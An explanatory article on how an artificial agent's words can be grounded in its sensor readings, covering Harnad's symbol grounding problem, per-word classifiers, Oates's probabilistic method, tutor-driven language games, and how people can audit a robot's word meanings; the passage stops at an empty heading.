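# Grounding word meaning in an artificial agent's sensory observations

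## What does it mean to tie a word to an agent's observations?

Word grounding is a research topic in artificial intelligence, robotics and cognitive science. It concerns how an artificial agent's words can connect to something other than more words, usually to what its sensors measure or what its motors do. An artificial agent here is any program that takes in data about its surroundings and acts on them, whether it controls a real robot or a figure in a simulated world. Some researchers who build such agents also want a person to be able to open the record for a word, see what makes the agent apply it, and correct it where it is wrong.

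A robot arm sits on a table, with a camera above it and a few objects within reach, and someone types "pick up the red mug". The camera produces a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light. Neither the letters in "red" nor the pixels indicate which numbers count as red, so to pick up the right object, some part of the robot's program has to connect the word with certain combinations of numbers. A high red value is not enough, since a white plate also reflects plenty of red light; the green and blue values have to be low. For practical purposes, the part of the program that makes this connection is what "red" means to the robot.

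People who know what red is have trouble defining it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) describes asking university students what red is. One usually answers that it is a colour, which gives its category but not its meaning. Others mention wavelengths, hexadecimal codes or retinal cells, but a child can find the red things in a room without knowing about any of these. Kennington concludes that "red" has no definition and that people learn it through experience with things that others call red.

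An agent also can't learn one fixed range of colours for each colour word, because the range depends on what the word describes. Roy (2005), in *Grounding words in perception and action*, points out that the colour of red wine might be called purple if it were paint, and the colour of red hair might be called orange. Roy describes a model by Gärdenfors that starts from fixed prototypes of the colours and projects them into the narrower range of colours that wines have, where "red" falls at the dark end. Convention also affects the choice of word, since Catalan speakers call the same wine black. But on this model no language could swap "red" and "white" for wines, because the prototype of white is closer to the colour of pale wines.

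### The symbol grounding problem

A dictionary cannot give the robot the connection it lacks. It may define "red" as the colour of blood and "blood" as a red liquid, which doesn't help a reader who knows neither word. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad bases an argument about computers and minds on this regress. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Every entry leads only to more characters, in what Harnad calls a merry-go-round. The task is very hard, though perhaps possible, for an adult who already has a first language. Codebreakers have done something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on a language they already had and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and a program that has only symbols is in the same position as that learner.

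Harnad's target was the symbolic artificial intelligence of the time, in which a program manipulates tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. An observer can interpret the program's output as being about mugs or horses, but only in a way that is, in Harnad's phrase, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", much as the meaning of a printed page depends on its readers. The symbol grounding problem is how to make the interpretation belong to the system itself. Defenders of the symbolic approach replied that one need only connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that this understates the problem, because most of what has to be explained is how the system picks out the objects its symbols refer to.

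Harnad did not think every program had to solve the problem. If an automated dictionary does its job with symbols alone, it needs nothing more. The table-top robot does have to solve it, because it cannot carry out its instruction without finding something red.

Harnad's own proposal has three layers. The lowest consists of *iconic representations*, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects project onto the sensors. The mug's icon would be the patch of shape and colour it casts on the camera. A system can overlay two icons to judge whether two inputs are the same and how much they differ. It cannot yet identify either input, because there are too many icons and they blend into one another. For example, a mug seen from above looks much like a bowl.

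The middle layer consists of *categorical representations*, which keep only the features of the icons that reliably distinguish members of a category from similar non-members. A category can be given a name at this layer because the system now responds the same way to every mug, whatever the angle or the light. Harnad suggested that neural networks could find these features by receiving icons with feedback about their names and adjusting the weight of each feature until they no longer confuse members with non-members.

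For Harnad, though, names alone are only an "inert taxonomy", and full meaning requires the third layer, where names combine by rule into *symbolic representations*. Suppose a system has learned from experience to identify horses and stripes. It can then learn a new word from the description "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". Someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from this description, because the new word inherits its grounding from the two old ones. Similarly, a robot that has seen red boxes and blue mugs can find its first red mug. Harnad required only that some set of words connect directly to the senses, and "horse" and "stripes" need not be among them. It is much less certain that all the rest of a language, including words such as "promise", can be built from such a set.

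### Meaning from text and meaning from sensing

Today's language models learn from text in a way that Harnad did not consider in his argument. They rely on an older idea from linguistics, the distributional hypothesis, which holds that the words appearing near a word reveal its meaning. Kennington illustrates it with a small table of counts. "Apricot" and "pineapple" both appear near "boil", "large", "sugar" and "water", while "digital" and "information" appear near "arts", "data", "function" and "summarized". Each word's counts form a row of numbers, and the rows for the two fruits match, so a program can tell that they are alike without observing a fruit. A language model learns far more informative rows by predicting the next word over huge amounts of text.

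From text alone, a robot could learn that "red" is a colour, that it is related to "green" and "yellow", and that people use it to describe apples and vehicles. A text may even contain the numerical code for a standard red, but the robot can't use that code until someone connects it to the camera's readings.

What a text-trained system misses can partly be measured. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's and models' representations of about 4,442 words. The models came close to people on features that have little to do with the senses, less close on sensory features, and least close on features that involve movement. Models that had also learned from images did better on visual features. However, *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites earlier work by Abdou and colleagues in which language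 models recovered part of the structure of perceived colour from text. Such a model may place orange between red and yellow but still be unable to tell which of two mugs in a camera image is red.

Philosophers disagree about whether an indirect link to the world, through text that people wrote, is enough to give words meaning. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the capacity that connects people's words to things in the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a text-only model has no senses but deny that it needs them to refer to things. They argue that text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it, and that training can favour internal states because they carry that information. Whichever side is right, a robot that must reach for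 a mug needs a direct link to it through its own sensors.

### Two other things called grounding

The word "grounding" is also used in neighbouring topics. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five uses, two of which are easy to confuse with the grounding of words in sensing.

Epistemic grounding is the practice of tying a system's statements to a store of information. Developers who call a chatbot "grounded" often mean that it retrieves documents and bases its answer on them. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that suggested diagnoses for blood infections, similarly relied on a base of medical rules and facts. If a robot consulted a kitchen inventory that listed a red mug on the second shelf, its claim about the mug would be grounded in this sense. But the inventory consists of words, so the robot would still have to find out what "red" looks like.

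The other use of "grounding" comes from the study of conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991) use the word for the work that speakers do to make sure that what one of them said has been understood, so that it becomes part of their common ground. The robot might ask whether the person means the mug beside the kettle, and the person might nod. This bears on sensing because two parties can connect the same word to slightly different things. If the person calls a rust-coloured mug red and the robot's program does not, a short exchange can settle the matter for the moment. This kind of grounding requires each side to already have some connection between the word and the objects on the table.

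### The parts of a grounded word

An *observation* is the unlabelled data that an agent's sensors deliver at one moment. For the robot, this is one camera image. Most systems separate the image into objects and measure several quantities for each, called *feature channels*, then attach words to these rather than to raw pixels. Channels need not be visual. Roy's survey includes systems that ground "round" in visual features, "heavy" in features of touch, and "push" in the structures that control movement. Here are invented readings for three objects on the table.

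| Object | Red light (0–255) | Green light (0–255) | Blue light (0–255) | Height (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug | 186 | 42 | 50 | 95 |
| Blue mug | 50 | 80 | 205 | 95 |
| Red box | 201 | 38 | 41 | 40 |

A *concept* is whatever in the agent determines which things a word applies to. It may be a short rule, or it may be spread across millions of connection weights in a neural network. A *word entry* is, more specifically, a stored record that fixes the meaning of one word for the agent and that a person can inspect. In the system described in *From Continuous Observations to Symbolic Concepts* (Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls, 2020), an agent learns which channels matter for a word and what value is typical on each. The entry for "blue" might contain the values 44 for red light, 76 for green and 215 for blue. An entry for "red" would have a high value for red light and low values for the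 other two, and would leave out irrelevant channels such as height.

Philosophers and linguists separate the rule behind a word from the things it covers. The rule is the word's *intension* and the things are its *extension*. Schlangen, Zarrieß and Kennington (2015), in *Resolving References to Objects in Photographs using the Words-As-Classifiers Model*, carry the distinction over to machines. There, the intension of a word is a function that takes the features of an object and returns a score for how well the word suits it. The extension is what comes out when the agent applies the function to every object in view and rescales the scores so that they add up to one:

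share of object *i* = score of object *i* ÷ sum of the scores of all objects

Suppose "red" scores 0.9 for the red mug, 0.1 for the blue mug and 0.8 for the red box. Dividing each score by the sum, 1.8, gives shares of 0.50, 0.06 and 0.44. The red mug and the box are nearly tied on "red" alone, and adding the word "mug" separates them. Removing the box changes the extension of "red" but not its intension.

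Two words can also share an extension and differ in intension. In a classic example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus. Similarly, if a table holds one red mug and two blue boxes, "red" and "mug" both pick out the mug, so an agent that had confused the two words would pass every test that used only those objects.

### What makes a meaning auditable

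An *audit* of a word compares what it means to the agent with what it should mean. The auditor has to declare this standard, called the *intended meaning*. In *A framework for auditing grounding claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2025) use the same instruction about the red mug to explain why success is not enough. An agent that picks up the right object may have responded to an incidental cue, or it may handle familiar combinations of words but fail on new ones. Quigley and Maynard also keep the agent's meanings separate from the auditor's standard. If one auditor counts a rust-coloured mug as red and another does not, they will reach different verdicts on the same robot, even though nothing inside it has changed. Quigley and Maynard develop formal tests from this, but a simpler question is what a person needs in order to check a word at all.

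First, the person has to see which parts of the observation count. If all the red objects in the robot's training were tall, its entry for "red" might give weight to height as well as colour, and someone reading the entry can see this. The entry should also let the person predict how the robot will treat an object it has never met, for instance that it will fail to recognise a low saucer as red. An auditor cannot rely on a description that reads well but does not allow such predictions. Finally, the person must be able to set the weight on height to zero and find that the robot now accepts the saucer as red. If the edit does not change the robot's behaviour, the entry did not determine that behaviour.

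Whether a word is grounded in an agent's observations is independent of whether people can inspect how the agent uses it. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, obeyed typed commands such as "pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks. Its rules were explicit, so a programmer could read exactly what "red" did in them. But SHRDLU had no sensors, and its "red" corresponded to a property that the programmer had written into the virtual blocks.

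Many current robots have the opposite combination. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that receives camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces movements. In a later discussion of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out such models as the interesting recent case because their training links perception, action and success, and so favours internal states that help produce the right result. That is a reason to call the models' words at least partly grounded, but the training does not produce an entry that a person can read.

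Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two of these models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Neither has a dedicated component for grounding. Any grounding "emerges implicitly" from training, and the models' inner workings remain largely a black box. To study the role of words, Wulff and Cangelosi therefore corrupted the instructions and traced the effects through the network. One of their methods, activation patching, runs the model on the corrupted instruction, replaces the internal values at one layer with those from the original instruction, and measures how much the predicted movement improves. Both models reacted strongly when the instruction was empty or when "left" became "right". They reacted comparatively little when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene, which suggests that nouns like "mug" may be poorly grounded.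 Wulff and Cangelosi add that their experiments show whether and where language influences the movement, but not whether the model interprets it correctly.

The tools that researchers use to look inside language models help less with robots. As *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) explains, a language model's words show directly what an internal state contributes, whereas a robot's output means something only after many correct steps. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a robot that put a can of alphabet soup into a basket on command, as in its training, but put the soup on the floor when they moved the basket five centimetres to the left. They then recorded the network's internal activity during one task and injected it while the robot was looking at a different scene. The model, π0.5, reproduced the movements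 of the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 trials. Stored movements seem to have guided the arm more than the sight of the basket did, and the researchers could discover this only by intervening in the network.

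## How does an agent work that has a separate classifier for each word?

An agent can have a separate scoring function for each word, called a *classifier*, which gives scores between 0 and 1. Schlangen and colleagues treat this kind of function as the word's intension. The design is older and simpler than a network such as π0.5, which uses the same weights for every word and so has no separate part for "red". With separate classifiers, a person can examine, retrain or delete one without affecting the others.

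### A word as a probability over sensor readings

*Grounding Word Meanings in Sensor Data* (Oates, 2003) defines the meaning of a word as the probability that a competent speaker would utter it, given a sensor's current reading. One of the sensors in the paper returns an object's average brightness, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Speakers almost always call the object "grey" when the reading is near 128. They never do near 0 or 255, because "black" and "white" fit better. The meaning of "grey" is therefore a curve over brightness that peaks in the middle of the scale.

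A robot cannot observe this curve directly. It can only track how often it hears "grey" at each brightness, which gives a second curve. The two curves are the same if the world contains a single object and the robot has a single sensor. With several objects in view, the robot doesn't know whether the speaker meant the one it was attending to. This is a version of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's puzzle, in which a stranger says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and the word could refer to the rabbit, its colour or many other things.

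Oates showed that this uncertainty distorts the curve in a simple way:

P(hear word | x) = α · P(utter word | x) + (1 − α) · β

Here x is the sensor reading, α is the probability that the speaker is talking about what the robot is attending to, and β is the probability that the word turns up in an utterance about something else. A low α flattens the hump and a high β lifts it, but the hump keeps its shape. Suppose also that speakers always use the word for some reading and never use it for some other. The highest and lowest points of the heard curve must then stand for 1 and 0, and the robot can stretch the curve back to its full range:

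P(utter word | x) = (P(hear word | x) − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

For example, a robot might hear "grey" in 10% of utterances at the ends of the brightness scale and in 60% at the middle. If it hears the word in 35% of utterances at another brightness, the true probability there is (0.35 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.5.

The robot also has to find out which sensor the word is about. An irrelevant sensor should produce a flat curve, but with limited data even that curve has bumps. Oates's program therefore computes the mutual information between the word and each sensor, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It then randomly re-pairs the sensor readings with the utterances many times and recomputes the mutual information each time. If the shuffled data rarely yield a value as high as the original, the program treats the word as referring to what that sensor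 measures.

Oates tried this on a robot with a camera and 32 blocks, which came in two sizes, four colours and four shapes. People arranged up to three blocks at a time, and other people described 50 of the arrangements aloud. The program even had to find the words for itself, as recurring patterns in the sound. For three of them, these are the probabilities that chance alone would produce so strong a link:

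| What the sensors measure | "red" | "small" | "above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area in pixels | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Height and width | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Position in the image | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Hue, saturation and intensity | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Relation between two objects | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

"Red" is clearly associated with colour. "Small" is associated with area, and almost as strongly with height and width, which also reflect size. "Above" is associated with the relation between two objects, and nearly with position too, since the blocks that people call "above" tend to be high in the image. An auditor should notice this, because a robot that took "above" to mean "high in the image" would often be right.

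### One classifier per word

Oates's program tests the sensors one group at a time. In the *words-as-classifiers* model, every word receives all the features at once and training determines which of them matter. The usual classifier is logistic regression:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

The list x contains the object's features, and the list w contains the word's weight for each feature. The expression w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b makes the word easier or harder to apply, and the rest of the formula converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

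Kennington, Dia and Schlangen (2015), in *A Discriminative Model for Perceptually-Grounded Incremental Reference Resolution*, trained such classifiers on recordings of people, mostly native German speakers, describing one of 15 puzzle pieces on a screen. The program measured 12 features of each piece, including its colour values, position and number of edges. It paired each word of a description with the features of the piece the speaker meant as a positive example, and with those of other pieces on the same screen as negative examples. Training adjusted the weights so that positive examples scored close to 1 and negative ones close to 0. Some negative examples were wrong, because when a speaker called one piece "red", a second red piece on the screen counted as "not red". Such errors do little harm as long as they are in the minority.

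In this example with invented numbers, a robot measures three features of each object: the share of its reflected light that is red, the share of its outline that is straight, and its height in decimetres. After training, "red" has a weight of 10 on red light, 0 on the other two features, and b = −4. "Box" has weights of 0 on red light, 6 on straight outline and −4 on height, and b = −1. One red box has values of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4 for these features, in that order. Its total for "red" is 10 × 0.7 − 4 = 3, which the formula turns into 0.95. Its total for "box" is 6 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 2.8, which becomes 0.94. To find the object that "red box" refers to, the robot multiplies the two scores for each object and picks the object with the highest product.

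| Object | Red light | Straight outline | Height (dm) | "red" | "box" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Blue box | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Red box | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The robot picks the right object, but its classifier for "box" is flawed. The classifier for "red" gives weight only to colour, as it should. The one for "box" gives weight to straight edges but also scores taller objects lower, perhaps because all the boxes in training were low. A cereal carton with the same outline and a height of 3 dm would score below 0.001, so the robot would not accept it as a box.

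A person who corrects the entry by setting the weight on height to zero also needs to lower b. With b unchanged, the red mug scores 0.69 as a box. With b lowered to −4, the two boxes and the carton all score 0.80 and the mug scores 0.10. The size of a weight also depends on the unit of measurement. If height were in millimetres, the original weight would be −0.04, which a hasty reader might overlook.

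Kennington and colleagues found a fault of this kind in one of their own classifiers. They varied the colour values given to the classifier for "gelb", German for "yellow", and held the other features constant. The score was high for yellow, but also for black. They suspected that the classifier had learned to rely on a low value for blue light, which yellow and black share. On a board without black pieces, this fault would never cause a wrong choice. The classifier for "Kreuz" (cross) correctly responded to shape rather than colour, though it also accepted a Z-shaped piece.

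With accurate transcripts of the speech, the program found the right piece in 63.9% of cases, against 7% for guessing. An earlier model, which first sorted the pieces by fixed properties such as colour and shape, was right in 56.4%. Kennington and colleagues think this sorting step throws away information that the word classifiers could have used.

Kennington and Schlangen (2015), in *Simple Learning and Compositional Application of Perceptually Grounded Word Meanings*, repeated the test with real pieces on a table under a camera. They had fewer than 800 training examples and a speech recogniser that made about 65 errors per 100 words. The program still picked the right piece, from about 32, 65% of the time. They also added classifiers for relations such as "above", which take the features of a pair of objects, including the distance between them and whether one is higher than the other.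 Plots of the scores showed high values for "Ecke" (corner) near the corners of the scene and for "grün" (green) on green. The plots for some words were slightly blurred, because the training pieces did not include every combination of colour and shape.

In this version, the program averaged the scores of the words in a simple phrase. Later versions could also multiply them, so one very poor fit could rule out an object.

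### From puzzle pieces to photographs

Puzzle pieces come in few shapes and colours, so Schlangen and colleagues applied the model to photographs of ordinary scenes, in which people had outlined and described the objects. In two of the three collections they used, ReferIt and RefCOCO, players of an online game described an object so that a partner could find it, usually in three or four words. In the third, which the researchers call GREXP, people wrote unambiguous descriptions that averaged about eight words.

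Schlangen and colleagues represented each outlined region with 1,024 numbers from GoogLeNet, a neural network trained to recognise the categories of objects in photographs. They took these numbers from the layer just before the network's output and added seven features: the coordinates of two corners of the region (four numbers), its area, its distance from the centre and the orientation of the image. They trained a classifier for every word that occurred at least 40 times in the training descriptions, using five negative examples for each positive one. They included words like "the", assuming that the classifier for a word people use with all kinds of objects would not favour any of them. They then tested whether the agent could pick the region that a new description referred to.

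| Collection | Words with a classifier | Random choice | Words as classifiers | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReferIt | 429 | 20% | 65% | 73% |
| RefCOCO | 503 | 16% | 61% | 70% |
| GREXP | 682 | 19% | 43% | 61% |

The earlier results come from networks that score a whole description at once and were tested on somewhat different splits of the data. The simple model came fairly close to those results on short descriptions but fell well behind on long ones. It also depended on good outlines: when a program generated 100 candidate regions for each ReferIt image, the model's accuracy fell to 9%, compared with 18% for the rival network.

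These scores are weaker evidence of grounding than they seem. On ReferIt, classifiers given only the seven added features, which mostly concern position and size, reached 60%, while those given only the 1,024 numbers from GoogLeNet reached 53%. "Left" and "right" are the most common content words in both game collections, so a program can often find the correct region without recognising what is in it.

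Because each word has its own classifier, Schlangen and colleagues could also test words individually. They measured how well each classifier ranked suitable regions above unsuitable ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.73. Nearly all of the words above 0.85 were concrete nouns, including "giraffe", "mug" and "umbrella". Colour words averaged only 0.60 and words for position 0.54. "Red", which was easy for Oates's robot with its colour sensor, was one of the harder words. Schlangen and colleagues suggest that GoogLeNet's numbers suit categories better than attributes because it was trained on categories.

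### Learning a word from a few examples

Moro, Black and Kennington (2019) acknowledged in *Composing and Embedding the Words-as-Classifiers Model of Grounded Semantics* that larger networks soon did far better on the same photographs. Kennington and Schlangen (2025) still defend the model in *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?*, but for other reasons. A classifier can take input from any sensor, and one earlier study used simulated muscle activity in a hand. Because the model works one word at a time, a robot can start looking for an object before the speaker has finished. The model also needs few examples, which matters if people are to teach a robot by talking to it.

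*Symbol and Communicative Grounding through Object Permanence with a Mobile Robot* (Torres-Fonseca, Henry and Kennington, 2022) tested this kind of teaching with 24 people, who taught words to Cozmo, a small toy robot that drove around a table with seven objects on it. When the robot stopped at an object and someone spoke, it took the last word they said as a description of what it saw. It used several camera frames of the object as positive examples and frames that went with other words as negative ones. In a 20-minute session, it heard about 19 words on average. People then asked it questions such as "where is the can?", and it answered 83% of them correctly. A version that could not track the objects' locations answered 70% correctly.

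Cozmo learned quickly in those 20 minutes partly because it relied on visual distinctions that CLIP had already learned. CLIP is a network trained on a large collection of images with captions, and it supplied the 512 numbers that each classifier received as input. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that this training used language data and leave a version without it for future work.

Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, measured how much such learning depends on the underlying network. The network was DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions and kept fixed. The program learned three invented words at a time, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", from five images each, and then named new images. When each word stood for one natural category, such as frogs or ships, logistic regression was right 95% of the time. Accuracy was 84% when a word covered two categories that the network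 represents similarly, and 54% when it covered two that the network represents very differently. Guessing would give 33%. Simpler learners, which stored an average image or the examples themselves, showed the same decline.

Vera then tested the effects of similar appearance and related meaning separately. Pairs of categories that looked alike but had little to do with each other were easier to learn, at about 88%, than related pairs that looked different, at about 82%. So a few examples are enough when the network already groups together the things people use a word for, but five examples help much less when the network keeps those things apart.

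Kennington and Schlangen also hope to combine the classifiers with language models. In a small experiment in 2025, they multiplied the numbers that represent each word in a language model by the weights of that word's visual classifier. The score rose from 0.78 to 0.81 on a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning, and from 49% to 56% on a yes-or-no test of inference. Two other ways of combining the numbers did not improve the scores. Both tests use only text, so the gains suggest that visual information can help a language model with words, but not that the model can apply those words to what a camera records.

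### Small elephants and fake guns

Critics object that the model learns each word independently. Moro and colleagues attribute this objection to Li and Boyer and to Emerson and Copestake, and add an older one from the philosopher Hans Kamp. He objected to treating a phrase as the overlap of its words' meanings, as combining the scores of separate words does. This works for "red box", which describes anything that is both red and a box, but not for phrases with many other adjectives.

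A small elephant is small for an elephant but huge next to a mug. Suppose a robot has learned "small" from objects on a table and now sees a mouse and an elephant calf. Its "small" classifier might give the mouse 0.99 and the calf 0.001, while its "elephant" classifier gives them 0.002 and 0.98 (these scores are invented). Multiplying the scores gives about 0.002 for the mouse and 0.001 for the calf, so the robot takes "the small elephant" to be the mouse. "Red wine" and "red hair", which Roy discussed, cause a similar difficulty because a single classifier for "red" cannot adjust the range of colors it accepts to suit the noun.

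Multiplying the classifiers' scores fails in another way for "fake gun", because a fake gun is not a gun. A good replica may score high on "gun" because it looks like one, but it may have no visible feature that corresponds to "fake". Multiplication also can't express that "fake" cancels part of the meaning of "gun".

These agents also have trouble with simpler phrases. Schlangen and colleagues' program chose the leftmost person when given "second person from left", because it could not count. Kennington and Schlangen had already noted in 2015 that their model did not handle "the cross that's not red".

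One approach is to combine the classifiers before applying them to any object. Moro and colleagues tried several ways to do this, depending on the type of classifier. When each word had a small neural network, they merged the networks for an adjective and a noun, or trained the noun's network further on the adjective's examples. When each word had a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on an object's features, they attached one tree to another. For "brown dog", an object that passes the tests for "brown" moves on to the tests for "dog".

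On RefCOCO descriptions without relations, adding up the scores from logistic regression gave 64%. Both ways of joining adjectives to nouns gave 62%, merging the networks for a whole phrase gave 60%, and attaching trees gave 39%. When Moro and colleagues included descriptions with relations, a method that treated the relation separately did slightly better than addition, at 63% compared with 62%. Their experiments therefore do little to answer the objection, but they don't settle it either, because ordinary descriptions of things in photographs probably include few phrases like "fake gun".

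The other reply is to put the classifiers inside a formal theory of how phrases get their meaning. One such theory, type theory with records, represents a word as a record made up of fields. Kennington and Schlangen reproduce the linguist Staffan Larsson's record for "right". One field holds the classifier's two weights, 0.800 and 0.010, and its threshold, 0.090. Another specifies the input, which is an object and a reading of its position. The remaining fields hold the classifier and the logical statement right(*x*), which rules of grammar and inference can combine with other statements. The record is also easy to interpret. Because the word is "right", the larger weight must belong to horizontal position, so vertical position hardly matters.

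In a theory of this kind, "fake" could have a rule that takes the meaning of "gun" and returns things that look like guns but are not. Someone would still have to write that rule or find a way for the agent to learn it. Schlangen and colleagues also point out that Larsson's early version used hand-made classifiers for a few words and was not tested on real data.

Verbs are another difficulty. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) argues that matching words to objects suits nouns but is incomplete for verbs, which often describe how an event unfolds over time. A classifier that receives the features of one object in one image has no access to the event. Schlangen and colleagues likewise found that descriptions of actions, such as "the man smiling at the woman", did not seem to help their program much.

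### When the inputs come from a neural network

In the puzzle experiments, each weight applied to a named quantity, such as the amount of blue light or the number of edges. In the photograph experiments, the classifier for "mug" has weights on 1,031 numbers, 1,024 of which come from inside GoogLeNet. A person who finds a large weight on the 417th number learns nothing about mugs, because nobody decided what that number should measure. The training method pushes many of the weights to zero, which leaves fewer numbers to examine but doesn't explain what they measure. Only the seven added features have known meanings, so a person could still check whether "left" depends on a region's position.

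Each word still has its own classifier, so a robot can learn a new word without retraining the underlying network, as Moro and colleagues point out. A person can also delete the classifier for "mug" or retrain it on better examples, but can't make it ignore colour by setting one weight to zero, because information about colour may be spread over hundreds of numbers.

To find out what affects such a word's scores, Moro and colleagues fed plain images of many colours through GoogLeNet and recorded the output of the classifier for "water". The scores varied with the colour, so the classifier had picked up colour information that is not apparent in GoogLeNet's numbers. They also looked for groups of words with similar weights. In their small neural networks, "yellow", "red", "green" and "blue" formed a group, but it also included "board". The weights from logistic regression formed no meaningful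 groups. The formula is as simple as it was for the puzzle pieces, but a person can interpret a word's weights only if the features have names, and designers decide whether they do before the agent learns any words.

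## How does an agent learn words as readable lists of sensory features?

Nevens and colleagues designed an agent whose features all have names, such as area, number of corners and amount of blue light. Its entry for a word lists some of these features, with three numbers for each. The mean is the typical value for things the word applies to, and the standard deviation measures how much those things vary. A certainty score between 0 and 1 measures how sure the agent is that the feature matters for the word. The weights of a logistic classifier indicate only whether more of a feature raises or lowers the classifier's score, while the agent's entry also describes a typical example. A person who reads the three colour values for "blue" can therefore mix that blue on a screen.

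### Learning words from a tutor

The agent learns each word's list of features by playing *language games*. In a language game, one agent says a word to direct another's attention to something both can observe, and then gives feedback. Researchers have used such games since the 1990s to study how groups of agents could develop a shared vocabulary. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (2020) explains that each player perceives the scene through its own sensors and has no access to the other's internal state. The learner therefore has only the word, the scene and the feedback to learn from.

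In Nevens and colleagues' version, a tutor knows 19 words and a learner starts with none. The words cover eight colours, three shapes, two sizes, two materials (metal and rubber) and four positions (left, right, front and behind). The tutor and learner play with scenes from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images that each contain 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders.

The tutor picks an object as the topic and looks for a word that describes this object and nothing else in the scene. If the topic is the only cube, the tutor can use "cube". If no single word singles out the topic, the tutor picks another object or another scene. The learner points to the object that best matches its entry for the word. The tutor then points to the topic, so that the learner can improve the entry.

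When the learner first hears a word, it can't tell which channels matter, so it stores all of the topic's readings as typical values and gives every channel a certainty of 0.5. After one game, its entry for "blue" may describe a large blue rubber cube in the left half of the image.

### Matching a word to an object

To compare an entry with an object, the learner computes a z-score for each channel. This is the distance between the object's reading and the mean, measured in standard deviations. The learner turns it into a similarity:

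channel similarity = 1 − |z| ÷ 2, but never less than −1

A reading equal to the mean has a similarity of 1. At two standard deviations from the mean the similarity is 0, and beyond four it stays at −1. The learner then weights each similarity by the channel's certainty and takes the average:

match = sum of (certainty × channel similarity) ÷ number of channels

Suppose the table-top robot has an entry for "blue" and sees a blue mug and a violet box. The typical colour values below are close to those Nevens and colleagues give for "blue". The spreads, the certainties, the height channel and the two objects are invented.

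| Channel | Typical value | Spread | Certainty | Mug: reading | Mug: similarity | Box: reading | Box: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 44 | 10 | 1.0 | 50 | 0.70 | 74 | −0.50 |
| Green light | 76 | 10 | 1.0 | 80 | 0.80 | 61 | 0.25 |
| Blue light | 215 | 10 | 1.0 | 205 | 0.50 | 195 | 0.00 |
| Height (mm) | 60 | 20 | 0.1 | 95 | 0.13 | 50 | 0.75 |

The mug's match is (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.13) ÷ 4 = 0.50. The box's is (−0.50 + 0.25 + 0.00 + 0.1 × 0.75) ÷ 4 = −0.04, so the robot points to the mug. The box has the more typical height, but this adds little to its match because the certainty of that channel is only 0.1. The lower limit of −1 keeps a single extreme reading from dominating. An object with a red value of 200 would have a z-score of 15.6 on that channel, but its match would fall no more than that of an object with a z-score of 4.

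Because the formula divides by the number of channels, even a perfect blue object would score only 3.1 ÷ 4 = 0.78 here. This makes no difference when the robot compares objects for one word, since it divides every object's total by the same number. It would matter if the robot compared several words for one object, because an entry with many uncertain channels would have a lower maximum score.

### How a correction changes the entry

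After each game, the learner adjusts the typical values to include the topic:

new mean = old mean + (reading − old mean) ÷ number of examples so far

If the mug is the tenth example of "blue", the mean for red light moves from 44 to 44 + 6 ÷ 10 = 44.6. The learner updates the standard deviations in a similar way, without having to store earlier examples. It updates every channel, even those with low certainty, so that their values are up to date if they later become important.

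The learner adjusts the certainty scores by finding the set of channels that best separates the topic from the other objects in view. It starts with the channels on which the topic fits the entry better than any other object does. In the example, these are the three colour channels. It then tries adding other channels and keeps the combination with the largest gap in average fit between the topic and the next-best-fitting object. With the colour channels alone, the mug averages 0.67 and the box −0.08, a gap of 0.75. Adding height narrows the gap to 0.55. The learner therefore raises the certainty of each colour channel that is below 1 and lowers the certainty of height.

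A single game can mislead the agent. If the blue object is also the only one of typical height, height's certainty score will rise. Over many scenes, however, only the channels that regularly set blue things apart will keep a high score. The entry records what has been useful for telling objects apart in the agent's surroundings, which may differ from what a person would call the word's meaning. For example, if everything blue were also tall and everything else were short, the procedure would not drop height.

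The idea of adjusting one weighted set of attributes per word comes from Pieter Wellens, who used it in 2012 with attributes that were either present or absent. Other agents instead kept a list of possible meanings for each word and eliminated them one by one, but such lists become unmanageable when objects have many attributes. Nevens and colleagues extended Wellens's approach to measurements on a continuous scale.

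### How well the learner does

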